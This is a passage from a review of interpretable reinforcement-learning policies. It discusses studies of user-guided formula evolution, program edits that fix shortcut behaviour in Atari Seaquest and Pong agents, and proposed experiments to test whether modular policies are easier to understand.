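Virgolin and colleagues therefore tried a personal measure of interpretability in 2021. While their system evolved formulas, the user repeatedly chose the more interpretable of two. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and evolution favoured formulas that were accurate and likely to seem interpretable to that user. Users tended to prefer these formulas to ones found without a personal measure.

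A follow-up had a different result. In 2024, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues had people use such a system on two real-world datasets (*An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*). The participants then compared formulas without knowing which ones had evolved with their help. After giving only a little feedback, they tended to prefer the predefined formulas to the ones they had helped evolve. Nadizar and colleagues think people may need to give feedback for longer.

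The two results may be compatible, since a network can't learn someone's taste from a few answers. But both experiments measured which formulas people liked, which may not be the ones they understood best. In the motorway experiment, people liked one format better but predicted more accurately with another.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

None of these experiments asked people to find a mistake in a policy, although finding mistakes is one of the main reasons to want an interpretable policy. In the best test of this kind in Atari, by Greydanus and colleagues, saliency maps raised the number of students who recognised the more robust agent from 11 to 18 out of 31. Both agents were neural networks, so the test did not compare networks with programs.

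The evidence for programs comes from researchers who examined and edited their own. Kohler and colleagues looked at which inputs mattered most to their programs for Seaquest and Kangaroo. They describe the aim as rescuing divers in Seaquest and reaching a young kangaroo in Kangaroo, but neither the divers nor the young kangaroo was among the most important inputs. When the researchers watched the agents play, they saw them fighting sharks and monkeys instead, which earns points.

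They corrected the Seaquest program by adding one rule at the start, which sends the submarine up whenever a diver is at a particular position in its list of objects. The agent then rescued at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent.

The correction is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone understood the rest of the program, because the new rule runs first and overrides everything below it. The same rule could run before a deep network if other software supplied the diver's position, so a program has no real advantage over a network for this kind of edit.

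The Pong case is better evidence. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents can learn to rely on the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two positions are 99.9 per cent correlated in normal play, so the agent's score doesn't reveal the problem. Many policies did badly in a version they built where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

The problem in the Pong program above is visible in one of its six tests, which uses the opponent's position. Kohler and colleagues replaced that position with the ball's. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent's paddle is at 0.2 and the ball is at 0.6, but the opponent has stopped at 0.1. The original program moves the paddle down, because 0.1 is below 0.25. The edited program moves it up, as it would in normal play. In experiments, the edited program played the normal game as well as the original and didn't get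 worse when the opponent stood still.

Delfosse and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by hiding the opponent and training a new network. Editing one variable is much quicker. However, a similar shortcut should work for a network that receives the same list of positions, by replacing the opponent's position with the ball's. A convolutional policy would require redrawing the opponent's paddle at the ball's height in every frame.

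The program's main advantage here is that it makes the dependence easy to see. But Soligo and colleagues found the dependence without a program, when they noticed that their sparse Pong network relied heavily on the opponent's position, and Kohler and colleagues knew about it before they read their program. A convincing test would give the program and a network to people who have never heard of the dependence and count how many find it with each.

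### Testing whether the parts help

None of these comparisons shows whether dividing a policy into parts makes it easier to understand. A tree and a network also differ in their arithmetic, their layout and how much a person has to read, so better results with the tree can't be attributed to its parts alone.

Kohler and colleagues divided one policy by hand. Their tree programs could not match the deep network in Tennis, so they made two programs of 32 nodes each, one for when the player is above the opponent on the screen and one for when the player is below. A single test chooses between them. The combination scored higher than a single program with 32 or 64 nodes. Each half has an obvious purpose, but the researchers did not test whether people understood the divided program better.

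The driving experiment with 34 people offers an indirect comparison. Its written version had a paragraph for each leaf of the tree, listing all the conditions that lead to that leaf. A balanced tree with four leaves contains three tests, while its written version contains eight conditions, two in each paragraph. The text is longer, but a reader can understand each paragraph on its own. There was no significant difference between the two versions in accuracy, time or ratings, although an experiment with so few people could easily miss a small difference.

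A better experiment could use the labyrinth champion, which has only eight learners. One group would see its teams and links, and another would see the same calculations written as one long program. A third group would get a convolutional network that solves the labyrinth equally well. Everyone would predict the agent's path in a new room and say what would change if a part were missing. They would also look for a planted fault, such as an action program with left and right swapped. A fourth group would only watch videos, because people can guess a lot from behaviour alone.

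Such an experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. If each person answered one question, it would take about 150 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 75 per cent correct. The participants would also need software to show them the bids, because one bidding round between four average programs involves about 145 pixels, too many to work through by hand. To keep the comparison fair, the people with the network would need an equally good display of what its channels detect.
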